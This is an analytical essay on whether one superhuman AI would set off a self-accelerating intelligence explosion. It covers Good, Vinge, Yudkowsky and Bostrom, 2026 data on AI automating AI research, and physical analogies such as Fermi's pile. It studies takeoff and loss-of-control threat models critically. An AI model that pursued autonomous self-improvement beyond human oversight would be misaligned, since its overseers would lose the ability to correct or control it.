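# Would one superhuman intelligence set off a self-accelerating takeoff? The argument, its analogies and how to test them

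## The claim and the five steps it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) that speeds up because each generation of AI is better than the last at building the next. In the usual account, it starts when one system passes a threshold near human skill at AI research. That system builds a better successor, which builds a still better one in less time, and this continues until AI far exceeds human ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more.

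The claim dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

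The dispute is over "unquestionably". Good's definition implies only that the first machine could design one better machine. An explosion also requires that better machine to produce another, the improvements not to dwindle, and the rounds not to take decades. Good doesn't argue for any of this in the passage. He was more cautious about timing, and in the same paper called it only "more probable than not" that someone would build the first machine within the twentieth century.

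Good had already used the word in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There he imagined educating a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it worked and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. At that stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". A note defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is a much weaker claim than growth that feeds on itself. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it does not.

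The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea famous as the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and added that superhuman intelligences would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", resulting in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He wrote "I have only analogies to point to" about what the world would look like a month or a day afterwards, and chose the rise of humankind among the animals. He also wrote that the prediction could fail if people never managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, because performance would then level off, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway.

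### Five steps

The claim that one superhuman system would set off a runaway has at least five parts:

1. Threshold: there is a level of ability at which AI improves AI better than people do.
2. Returns: each round of improvement makes the next one large enough to keep growth speeding up.
3. Pace: the rounds are short.
4. Brakes: shortages and ceilings do not stop the process early.
5. One system: a single system or project carries the process before others catch up.

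In theory, Good's definition guarantees the threshold, because a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. The definition does not establish whether real AI development has one such level, since AI research consists of many different jobs. The Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* contrasts coding, which people may soon do without writing any code themselves, with negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. AI could surpass people at one of these jobs years before the other.

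Good's "unquestionably" is least justified on the question of returns. Suppose the first successor is 50% better than the machine that designed it, the next 25% better, the next 12.5%, with the gain halving every time. Every machine designs a better one forever, as Good supposed, yet ability never reaches two and a half times its starting level. Now suppose instead that each round adds 50% and takes eighteen months. Ability grows about fifteenfold in a decade, but the growth rate stays the same. For growth to speed up, the percentage gains must get bigger from round to round, or the rounds must get shorter. Economists who model the loop therefore treat explosive growth as conditional. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing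 returns to ideas.

The pace of a takeoff depends on the size of the gain from each round of the loop and on how long the round takes, which Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several loops, including rewriting the software that surrounds an AI system, making the training process for the next model more efficient, and finding new ways to make faster chips. A software change can go back into the research almost at once, while a new chip may need years of manufacturing and construction. If every round brings the same gain, governments might struggle to follow a takeoff of ten three-month rounds, which would take two and a half years, but ten three-year rounds would give them thirty years to adapt.

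Every growth process stops somewhere, so the brakes step asks whether this one would stop early. If AI ability levels off just above that of the best human researchers, there was no explosion, but a ceiling a thousand times above their ability would hardly matter to the people living through the growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) names four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Diminishing returns belong to the returns step, and long training runs to the pace step. The other two count as brakes because either could halt a loop that was otherwise accelerating.

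The one-system step gets the least argument, perhaps because the phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine" already implies it. In 1962 Good expected machines to communicate so closely that whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition, and he pictured an American and a Russian machine deciding to merge. Today, "one system" would be one company running a great many copies of its best model. But the first four steps don't imply that only one company will have such a model, and an intelligence explosion could be spread across several rival developers.

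The full claim needs all five steps, so it deserves less confidence than any one of them. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it hold, should give the whole claim about 33%. These numbers are invented, and some steps are more doubtful than others. The steps also differ in how much the argument depends on them. If only the one-system step is false, the argument still leads to a runaway, but it doesn't if the step about returns is false.

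People often treat evidence for one step as evidence for all five. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, gave an AI agent a job he had been doing by hand, which was to cut the time needed to train Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. According to the Hindustan Times, Karpathy had got the time down to just over two hours. Without help, the agent cut it to one hour and 48 minutes in two days, and to one hour and 39 minutes five days later. The agent beat a very strong human on this narrow task, and the rounds took days, so the story supports the threshold and pace steps. It doesn't support the returns step. The agent saved about 13 minutes in the first two days and 9 in the next five, and it produced a faster way to train a model far too weak to do the agent's job, so the gains did not feed back into the agent.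 A week's work on a small model also doesn't show what brakes would apply at the frontier, or whether one developer would pull ahead.

### Speeding up and running away

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has two meanings in current use. Ord applies the term to any contribution AI makes to building better AI, even if people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". RSI in Ord's broader sense is already under way. That sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether progress speeds up at all.

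Suppose AI tools double the speed of an AI research laboratory, and its speed then stays at that level. Ten years of work now takes five. AI has sped up AI research, but only once. For the research to keep accelerating, the faster work has to produce tools that raise the speed again, and those tools must do the same.

Economists have a stricter term for this second case, self-sustaining acceleration, which means growth in AI ability that keeps speeding up with no increase in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. The condition about inputs matters because AI companies have been buying far more chips every year, so rising AI ability may reflect that spending. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but they use the word "explosion" only if years of advances also arrive in months or less. Forethought's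 *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise keeps "intelligence explosion" for a feedback loop that makes progress very fast. A laboratory whose progress sped up by a few per cent a year on a fixed stock of chips would have self-sustaining acceleration, but its progress would not look like an explosion for a long time.

A fast takeoff need not be discontinuous. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, but progress can be extremely fast and still follow a smooth curve. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates the difference with older technologies. Guns improved for centuries through many small inventions, faster after the industrial revolution but without a leap. Powered flight went from impossible to possible in a few years, partly because so few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a leap, because a bomb that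 lacks one essential part is mostly useless.

The essay's main argument is that self-improvement alone does not put AI in the same class as the bomb. If a machine better than people at everything would make progress very fast, then the rate of progress has to rise a great deal between now and that machine. But it could rise steadily, because AI that helps researchers a little comes before AI that helps them a lot. A jump requires a kind of self-improvement that is available to systems just above some level of ability but not to those just below it. If the research is equally difficult in both cases, a steady rise leads to human-level AI sooner than a jump does, because weaker systems speed up the work along the way. It also gives warning, since smaller accelerations come before the large one.

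### Why the question is live in late 2026

For most of its history, this argument was about machines that didn't exist. AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% in August.

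Those figures come from the warning that twenty-two researchers published in September 2026. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Their case rests partly on how many researchers a single company could run as software. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) in a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's day of work. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate makes the large assumption that AI with expert research skills will cost about as much to run as current models. But the frontier companies employ only thousands of researchers, so the change would be enormous even if the estimate were far too high.

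From there, Hinton and Bengio argue that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation. They calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns to research stay near the central historical estimates and no other bottleneck appears. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They say an explosion "could" happen, whereas Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. This distinction is easily lost in retelling. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) first has them saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, and reports further down that they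 consider one far from certain.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder among the authors, had already estimated the probability of part of the claim. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a 60% or better chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. His figure for 2027 is 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Clark reasons mainly from public tests of the skills that AI research requires. One of Anthropic's tests is to make the training of a small language model run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026; a human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Another test is to fine-tune small models to do better on standard benchmarks. The best AI systems scored 25% to 28% on it,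 against 51% for human teams.

This forecast is about the threshold, and it may fall short even of that, since an AI could build a successor unaided without building a better one than people would. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he argues that it may not need to, because most progress in the field comes from patient engineering. He expects uncreative systems to improve themselves more slowly than inventive ones, so a slow takeoff could follow even if the forecast comes true.

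Experts who expect AI to take over more of AI research still disagree about whether progress is then more likely to accelerate or plateau, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report also warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works and the same measurements can fit either view.

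## What a balanced pen, dominoes, freezing water and a nuclear pile each show

The balanced pen comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. In a five-minute talk from 2007, he argued that intelligence is the source of technology, so if people can use technology to improve intelligence, that "closes the loop". People with better brain-computer interfaces could design still better ones, whose users could improve them further. An AI rewriting its own source code would be the purest case. The key idea, he said, is that "if you can improve intelligence even a little, the process accelerates", like a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way as soon as it tilts.

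People still quote these lines, sometimes with the wrong date. According to the forum thread *What is the source of this Yudkowsky quote?*, the book *Artificial Intelligence in Byte-Sized Chunks* uses them to illustrate the mood after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The lines date from 2007, so they can't be a reaction to GPT-3.

The pen returns at the end of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). This time it belongs to an argument about the fate of civilisation, which runs roughly as follows:

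1. Civilisation is now in an unstable state, because smarter systems would have an easier time making themselves smarter, just as a tilted pen falls faster and faster.
2. Extinction is a stable state, because a dead planet stays dead.
3. Anything in an unstable state eventually ends up in a stable one.
4. Superintelligence and extinction are the only stable states available.
5. So civilisation will end in either superintelligence or extinction.

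Yudkowsky does not state the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. He asks whether civilisation must eventually wander into one state or the other, then immediately admits that "the logic of the above argument contains holes", and names one, the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes his example: a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning infers what a mind will do from what it could do, without considering motive. Unlike a falling pen, people can decide what happens next and may choose not to build a self-improving machine. The 2008 chapter also allows that a machine able to improve itself quickly might choose to do so slowly. Yudkowsky still suspects that in practice the alternatives are "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

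The unstated premise is probably the bigger weakness. A civilisation might agree to keep AI below the critical level and enforce the agreement indefinitely. A few paragraphs later, Yudkowsky gives his reason for doubting that any such arrangement would last. He argues that people who never aged would still eventually die in accidents, and that a species that runs some risk of extinction every year will likewise eventually die out. To have an even chance of lasting another million years, humanity would have to keep the yearly risk below about 7 in 10 million. This is a good reason to doubt that the present state of affairs can last a million years, but no reason to expect it to end this century. "Becoming smarter" could also be slow, with many systems improving side by side, so the argument could be sound even if a fast takeoff were impossible.

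It also matters whether a stable state is an attractor, meaning a state that a system moves towards from a range of starting points. A pen lying on the table is in a state that is both stable and an attractor. Yudkowsky notes that extinction is stable but not an attractor, because there is a large gap between almost extinct and extinct, and survivors of a catastrophe can rebuild. *the lethal reality hypothesis*, an exchange on the LessWrong forum, calls extinction an absorbing state, one that a system never leaves once it has entered. One participant thinks the same is partly true of a highly competent "singleton", a single power with no rivals.

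Salamon (2011), writing for the institute under its earlier name, applied the idea of an attractor to the design of AI systems. Salamon argued that a wide range of initial designs, if developed to the point of recursive self-improvement, would end up choosing actions to maximise some measure of value. Salamon also thought that a fairly rapid takeoff was much more likely than a slow one, but this needs a separate argument, because the attractor claim is about the kind of system that results, and a system can approach an attractor at any speed.

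### The pen

A pen standing exactly on its tip is in unstable equilibrium, a state of balance from which any small push grows. Once the pen tilts, gravity turns it further, and for small tilts the turning force is proportional to the tilt. A pen at two degrees therefore gathers speed twice as fast as a pen at one degree. For a uniform rod of length L, the tilt θ obeys

θ″ = (3g / 2L) · sin θ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. While the tilt is small, it grows as e^(ωt), with ω = √(3g / 2L). For a rod 15 cm long, ω is about 9.9 per second, so the tilt grows tenfold every 0.23 seconds. A pen let go at a tilt of 0.1 degrees hits the table after about 0.76 seconds.

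The size of the first push hardly matters. A pen that starts 0.01 degrees from the vertical takes only 0.23 seconds longer to fall than one that starts at 0.1 degrees. If it starts a million times closer to the vertical than 0.1 degrees, it still hits the table in just over two seconds. Yudkowsky wanted the analogy to show that a small gain in an AI's ability makes the next gain easier, and that the process needs no further help from outside. Of the five steps, the pen illustrates returns.

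A falling pen is a weaker analogy for an intelligence explosion than it seems, because an explosion needs the growth rate to rise and the pen's never does. The pen does turn through more degrees in each successive tenth of a second. But its tilt multiplies by roughly the same factor each time, so its growth rate barely changes, like that of an AI that gets 50% better every eighteen months. By the end of the fall, the growth rate is about 10% lower than at the start, because the force no longer grows in proportion to the tilt.

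The balanced pen also doesn't show how fast a takeoff would be. A pen falls in under a second because it is short. A pole 15 metres long is just as unstable but takes ten times as long to fall. Someone who knew only that civilisation was unstable would not know whether ability would grow tenfold in a week or a century.

A balanced pen has no threshold, because any push will make it fall. That makes it an odd analogy for a runaway set off by the first superhuman system. Writing, printing and computers all made people better at inventing things, so if civilisation were balanced like the pen, it should have started falling long ago. Perhaps it did, and the fall is slow. In that case, the first superhuman machine would be one more step in a process that had already begun.

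Yudkowsky would say that something was holding the pen up. He argues in his 2008 chapter that earlier feedback was never complete. Human brains have changed little in 10,000 years, however much knowledge people have added, and natural selection improves organisms without much improving itself. An AI, he argues, could rewrite the system that makes the improvements. This is a serious reply and may be right, but the argument then depends on whether AI will remove the earlier constraint all at once. That is a question about AI research, which the pen analogy can't answer.

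Whether an upright pen is unstable depends on the shape of its end. A pen 8 mm wide with a flat end, standing on a level table, has a threshold at a tilt of about three degrees. It rocks back if tilted less than that and falls if tilted further.

### Supercooled water

The flat-ended pen is metastable, meaning that it stays up after a small push but falls after a large enough one. The standard example of metastability is supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point. A shake or a speck of dust can turn a bottle of it to slush in seconds. People often describe takeoff as a phase change, and of the four analogies, freezing water is the closest to the claim about a first system that passes a threshold.

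Below 0 °C, water gives up energy when it freezes, so it may seem surprising that it can stay liquid. The obstacle is that a new crystal needs a surface, and making a surface costs energy. For a round crystal of radius r, the total change in energy is

ΔG = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg

where γ is the cost of each unit of surface and Δg is the energy released by each unit of volume that freezes. The cost grows with the square of the radius and the gain with its cube. In a very small crystal the surface matters more, so growing costs energy and the crystal melts back. The balance tips at the critical radius

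r* = 2γ / Δg

and beyond it every extra layer of ice more than pays for itself. For water at −10 °C, the critical radius is about 5 nanometres. A crystal just below that size tends to vanish, and one just above it tends to take over the bottle.

In AI, a system below the critical size would be one whose help with research creates more work than it saves, perhaps because people spend so long checking and repairing its output. A system above the critical size would gain enough from each improvement to make the next one. The physics supports the threshold step to the extent that it shows a smoothly rising quantity can still have a sharp dividing line. It would support the step fully only if AI research had something like a surface penalty, which is large for weak systems and matters less as they improve.

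Physicists can say with confidence which way supercooled water will go, but often not when. A crystal of the critical size has to form by chance, out of the random motion of molecules, and the energy barrier it must get over has the height

ΔG* = 16πγ³ / 3Δg²

The average waiting time grows as e^(ΔG*/E), where E is the typical energy of thermal motion. Because the barrier is in the exponent, a small error in the barrier causes an enormous error in the waiting time. If a physicist calculates a barrier of 60 times E but has underestimated γ by 10%, the true barrier is a third higher and the true waiting time is about 400 million times longer. For pure water at −10 °C, the barrier is on the order of a thousand times E, so the water would in effect never freeze unaided. Water in a real bottle freezes because dust gives the crystal a surface to start on. Tiny droplets of very clean water stay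 liquid down to about −38 °C.

Even if civilisation is metastable, with superintelligence on the far side of the barrier, we can infer only the direction of the change, not its date. It might be fairer to compare AI development to water that somebody is steadily cooling, because companies spend heavily to make each system more able than the last rather than waiting for a chance fluctuation. Cooling from −10 °C to −20 °C halves the critical radius and cuts the barrier to about a quarter, and if the cooling continues, freezing becomes certain. The date then depends on how fast someone cools the water. For AI, that means it depends on money, chips and researchers, which we can't predict from the physics of freezing.

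Accounts of the freezing-water analogy less often mention what happens after freezing starts. Freezing releases heat, which warms the water that is still liquid. In a bottle of supercooled water at −10 °C, about an eighth of the water turns to ice very quickly, and by then the whole bottle has reached 0 °C. The rest freezes only as fast as the heat can escape. The process passes a real threshold and runs away, but then slows with about seven-eighths of the water still liquid. AI progress might slow in the same way if, for instance, an early burst of better software used up the improvements that researchers can test on existing chips.

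Freezing also helps show whether one system would take off alone. A single ice crystal dropped into a still bottle of supercooled water can spread through all the liquid before another one forms. In colder water, crystals appear in many places and grow until they meet. The result depends on how long one crystal takes to cross the bottle compared with how long the next one takes to appear. If rival AI companies reach the threshold six months apart and takeoff lasts three years, several of them will be taking off at the same time. If takeoff lasts three weeks, the first may finish before the second starts. The claim that takeoff would have a single winner therefore depends heavily on the claim that it would be fast, and anyone who doubts the second should also doubt the first.

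### Dominoes

Falling dominoes are the most familiar of these images and the worst argument for acceleration. They are usually meant to show one advance leading to the next, as when AI learns to write code, which lets it run experiments, which lets it design better models. Each standing domino is metastable, like the flat-ended pen, so the first one falls only if the push exceeds a threshold. Once it falls, the rest of the row follows, however long it is.

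In a row of equal dominoes, the wave soon settles to a constant speed, roughly a metre per second for ordinary dominoes. The hundredth domino falls no harder or faster than the tenth, because each one releases only the energy it gained when someone stood it up. The analogy shows how a small event can have distant effects, and it might suit the spread of AI from one industry to another, but it doesn't support the returns step of the argument.

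Some domino chains do grow. A domino can knock over another about 1.5 times its height, so a person can set up a row in which each domino is that much taller than the one before. If the first is 5 cm tall, the thirteenth is about 6.5 metres tall, 130 times the height of the first, and the flick of a finger is enough to start the row falling.

This looks much more like an intelligence explosion, but the growing row is a poor model of one for two reasons. The more obvious is that somebody had to build the 6.5 metre domino and stand it up beforehand, whereas in the loop that Good described, the first machine designs the second. The dispute is about whether the first machine could do that well enough.

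The other feature is timing. Taller dominoes take longer to fall, in proportion to the square root of their height, so each step takes about 22% longer than the last, and the final domino takes more than eleven times as long as the first. Height therefore grows roughly with the square of elapsed time, which is slower than exponential growth. Each domino is 50% taller than the one before, but the percentage growth per second falls along the row, so having each step trigger a bigger one is not enough for a runaway. Something similar would happen to AI if each generation brought the same percentage gain but took longer than the last to train and test.

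A row of dominoes can also stop partway, since a single gap wider than a domino is tall will end the process. Such a gap could stand for a research task that AI can't yet do. Small chances of failure also add up. If each domino has a 99% chance of hitting the next one properly, a row of a hundred falls to the end only about 37% of the time. However reliable the dominoes are, each fall in a single row can cause at most one more, because each domino has only one neighbour to hit. For the number of events to grow, each must cause more than one other on average, as happens in a nuclear chain reaction.

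### Fermi's pile

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from the atom "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile, a stack of graphite and uranium they had built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. Yudkowsky tells this story in the 2008 chapter as a "loosely analogous historical surprise" for people who think that AI will always progress slowly.

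When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape or are absorbed, and some split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new events each event causes (here, further splittings). A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers, and the crew finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December 1942. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k down until the team was ready.

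The next day Fermi had the last rod pulled out in stages. At each stage the radiation rose and then levelled off, and at the first he pointed to the place on the graph where it would stop. At 3.25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would not level off, and it kept climbing. Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* describes the team watching the chart recorder's pen for twenty-eight minutes before Fermi had the reaction shut down. The radiation doubled about every two minutes, increasing around 16,000 times in total, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

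Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, reports that k was only about 1.0006 with every absorber removed. Yudkowsky takes this small margin to show that a self-improvement that triggers 1.0006 others on average is hugely different from one that triggers 0.9994. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, yet the pile went from a reaction that died out to one that sustained itself. He argues that AI ability could likewise rise smoothly with the effort people put in, then leap once improvements begin to sustain themselves.

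The arithmetic supports him about the long run. With k at 0.9994, a single starting neutron leads on average to about 1,700 neutrons in total before the chain ends. With k at 1.0006, the expected total grows without limit until something in the pile changes. Of the four analogies, the pile most clearly distinguishes AI that speeds up research from AI that sustains its own progress. In a laboratory just below the threshold, AI would turn each human idea into a long series of further improvements. The laboratory's progress might look explosive from outside, but it would come to a halt if people stopped contributing ideas.

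Crossing the threshold makes little difference in the short run. After ten seconds, or about a hundred generations, a burst of neutrons would have grown by 6% in the pile with k at 1.0006 and shrunk by 6% in the other. Growth is extremely slow when k is just above 1 and gets faster only as k rises further. Just below 1, the effect is already large and rises smoothly with k, so anyone measuring the pile could tell that it was nearing the threshold. One neutron leads to 10 in all when k is 0.9, to 100 when k is 0.99, and to 1,000 when k is 0.999.

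Smyth records that Fermi's team took readings throughout the pile's construction so as not to reach the critical size by accident, and that these readings let them predict what that size would be. Earlier experiments had led the physicists to underestimate the multiplication factors, so the pile went critical when only part of the planned structure was standing. The readings taken during construction corrected the estimate in time. For AI, the equivalent would be to track how much each AI-made improvement contributes to the next while that number is still below 1.

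#### Why the pile was slow

At k = 1.0006, the radiation doubles in about 1,155 generations, so the doubling time depends on how long a generation lasts. According to the 2008 chapter, every 100 splittings release 242 prompt neutrons, which emerge within about a ten-thousandth of a second. Another 1.58 arrive on average ten seconds later, from the decay of fragments left by the splitting. These few delayed neutrons raise the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second, and so the doubling time to about two minutes. If all the neutrons had been prompt, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, and nobody could have moved a rod fast enough to control it.

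The delayed neutrons make up only 0.65% of the total, but without them k would have been about 0.994 and each chain would have died out. So the reaction had to wait for the delayed neutrons in every generation, although more than 99% of neutrons were released almost instantly.

This undercuts another of Yudkowsky's morals, that judging the speed of a real AI by the speed of AI research is the same mistake as judging the speed of nuclear reactions by the speed of physics research. He says that once the pile existed, things happened on the timescale of nuclear interactions, and that transistors are also far faster than neurons. But the reaction in Fermi's pile took about a million times longer to double than a prompt neutron took to get from one splitting to the next. A loop with fast parts is still slow if it needs a slow part to stay above 1. For example, if better software can't sustain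 growth without new chips, takeoff will go only as fast as chip-making, however fast the software runs. *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for sudden takeoff) similarly objects that the model gives little insight into how long an AI might take to improve itself. Neutron generations are short because of facts about uranium that carry no information about AI.

If k rises by about another 0.65%, the reaction no longer needs to wait for the delayed neutrons, a state physicists call prompt criticality. In a later experiment, they produced it for about a hundredth of a second by dropping a slug of nuclear material through a hole in a larger assembly, and the number of neutrons grew by up to a trillion times. With k at 1.02, the number of neutrons in a pile like Fermi's would double about every five thousandths of a second, so a 2% change in k would have cut the doubling time from minutes to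 milliseconds. If AI development has a fast loop that is just short of sustaining itself, a modest improvement could make takeoff far faster than anything seen before it. Yudkowsky uses the same term for AI, saying that one that decided to rush ahead with improving itself would "go prompt critical".

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement warns that if some effect unknown to the experimenters had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the radiation rose, faster than people could react, Chicago would have an exclusion zone today. A similar surprise occurred in the Castle Bravo test, which released three times the expected energy because one form of lithium in the fuel reacted when the bomb's designers had believed it was inert.

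#### What k assumes

Fermi was using the word exactly when he told his team that "the curve is exponential". With a fixed k and a fixed generation time, growth never gets faster than exponential, and the pile's doubling time stayed at two minutes. The pile passes a test that the single row of dominoes fails, because its neutrons multiply without an outside supply. But for the doublings to get faster, either k would have to rise as the reaction proceeds or the generations would have to get shorter. The supplement's imagined accident, in which stronger radiation raises k, is therefore a closer match to an intelligence explosion than the Chicago reaction.

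Diminishing returns would lower k. The pile ran for twenty-eight minutes and used up a negligible part of its several tonnes of uranium, so the last neutron had as many atoms to hit as the first. But if people and machines find the easy improvements early in AI research, each discovery leaves fewer for the next round, and k could start at 2 and fall below 1 after a few rounds. Neutrons are also all alike, so a physicist can count them, whereas one AI improvement may save a second and another a year. Until someone decides what counts as one improvement, k for AI research has no definite value.

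Sceptics of the nuclear comparison often say that every such process runs into a limit. If Anyone Builds It answers with an imagined dialogue in which one speaker, reassured by this point, stacks uranium bricks without fear. The other replies that a bullet also has a maximum speed and can still pierce skin. That is a fair answer to anyone reassured by the mere existence of a limit, but it doesn't show that the limit for AI is high. Reactor designers can build in a low limit by arranging the materials so that the reaction weakens as it heats up. The supplement says that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. If so, nobody can calculate whether the multiplication factor for AI research is above or below 1, and the comparison can't settle the question.

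In *New report*, the post announcing his 2013 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later outlined a project that looks for underlying causes instead of relying on "analogies to allegedly similar historical events". The main question, he wrote, is whether investments in thinking keep giving returns that a system can reinvest. Whether or not the charge of circularity holds, none of the four analogies answers that question, but each makes it clearer what an answer would have to contain.

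| Picture | Step it bears on | What it requires of AI | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen on its tip | Returns | Any gain in ability, however small, makes further gains easier | It has no threshold, its growth rate never rises, and its speed comes from the length of the pen |
| Supercooled water | Threshold; one system, if growth is fast compared with the gap between rivals | Costs that defeat weak systems but matter less and less to stronger ones | It suggests that a crossing is near when the waiting time could be almost anything, and people forget that released heat soon slows the freezing |
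| Row of equal dominoes | Threshold, at the first push only | Each advance is enough to set off the next | It shows spread at a constant speed, and one gap stops it |
| Row of growing dominoes | Returns, in appearance | Each system creates a more capable one | Somebody stood the larger dominoes there in advance, and each fall takes longer than the last |
| Nuclear pile | Threshold, returns and pace | Each improvement causes more than one other of equal value, and goes on doing so | It treats k as fixed although discoveries can run out, and fast neutrons suggest a fast loop although the real pile waited for slow ones |

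## Whether the analogies assume the conclusion

Comparing AI to a pen balanced on its tip assumes that small gains in ability grow, which is the claim in dispute. A nudged pen falls, whereas a nudged ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back. Near the point of balance, the force on each is proportional to its distance from that point, and the only difference is that it pushes the pen away and the ball back. A sceptic could just as easily compare AI to the ball.

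This objection doesn't show that the claim is false. An argument is circular if nobody who doubted its conclusion would have a reason to accept its premise, and the pen argument is circular if it contains nothing but the pen. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on his claim that an AI could rewrite the system that makes the improvements, and he uses the pen only to illustrate that claim.

An argument can also assume fast growth without using an analogy to pens or dominoes. Critics have made this complaint in most detail against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known case for a fast takeoff, which he defines as one that takes minutes, hours or days.

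### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom says that the speed at which an AI improves depends on two quantities:

speed of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that people and machines put in, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the AI's intelligence by one unit. The formula is close to a definition, so it is hard to disagree with. To derive an explosion from it, Bostrom has to say how the two quantities change as the AI improves.

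The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports what Bostrom's assumptions lead to: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Those figures come out if people supply a constant effort that would by itself double the AI's ability every 18 months, while the AI adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence, I. At the start, when I = 1, the AI contributes as much as the people do. Recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The equation is then

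dI/dt = a · I · (1 + I)

where a is about 0.0385 per month. This is singular growth, meaning growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held for ever.

The dramatic acceleration comes almost entirely from the assumption about recalcitrance. The table below changes that assumption and keeps everything else the same, including the starting speed.

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
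|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (1/I) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises with intelligence (I) | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

Bostrom's formula fits every row, so we can't use it to choose between them. Watching the early months of a takeoff might not help much either, because the first doubling takes roughly a year in every row.

Bostrom chooses the top row on historical grounds. He supposes that people apply roughly constant effort and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which he says roughly matches Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in software. Constant effort would then produce larger and larger gains, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I.

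Thorstad replies that the historical record fits neither supposition. Effort increased over time, because research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 and the industry needed far more labour and capital to keep up the doubling. Intelligence did not double along with the hardware either. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

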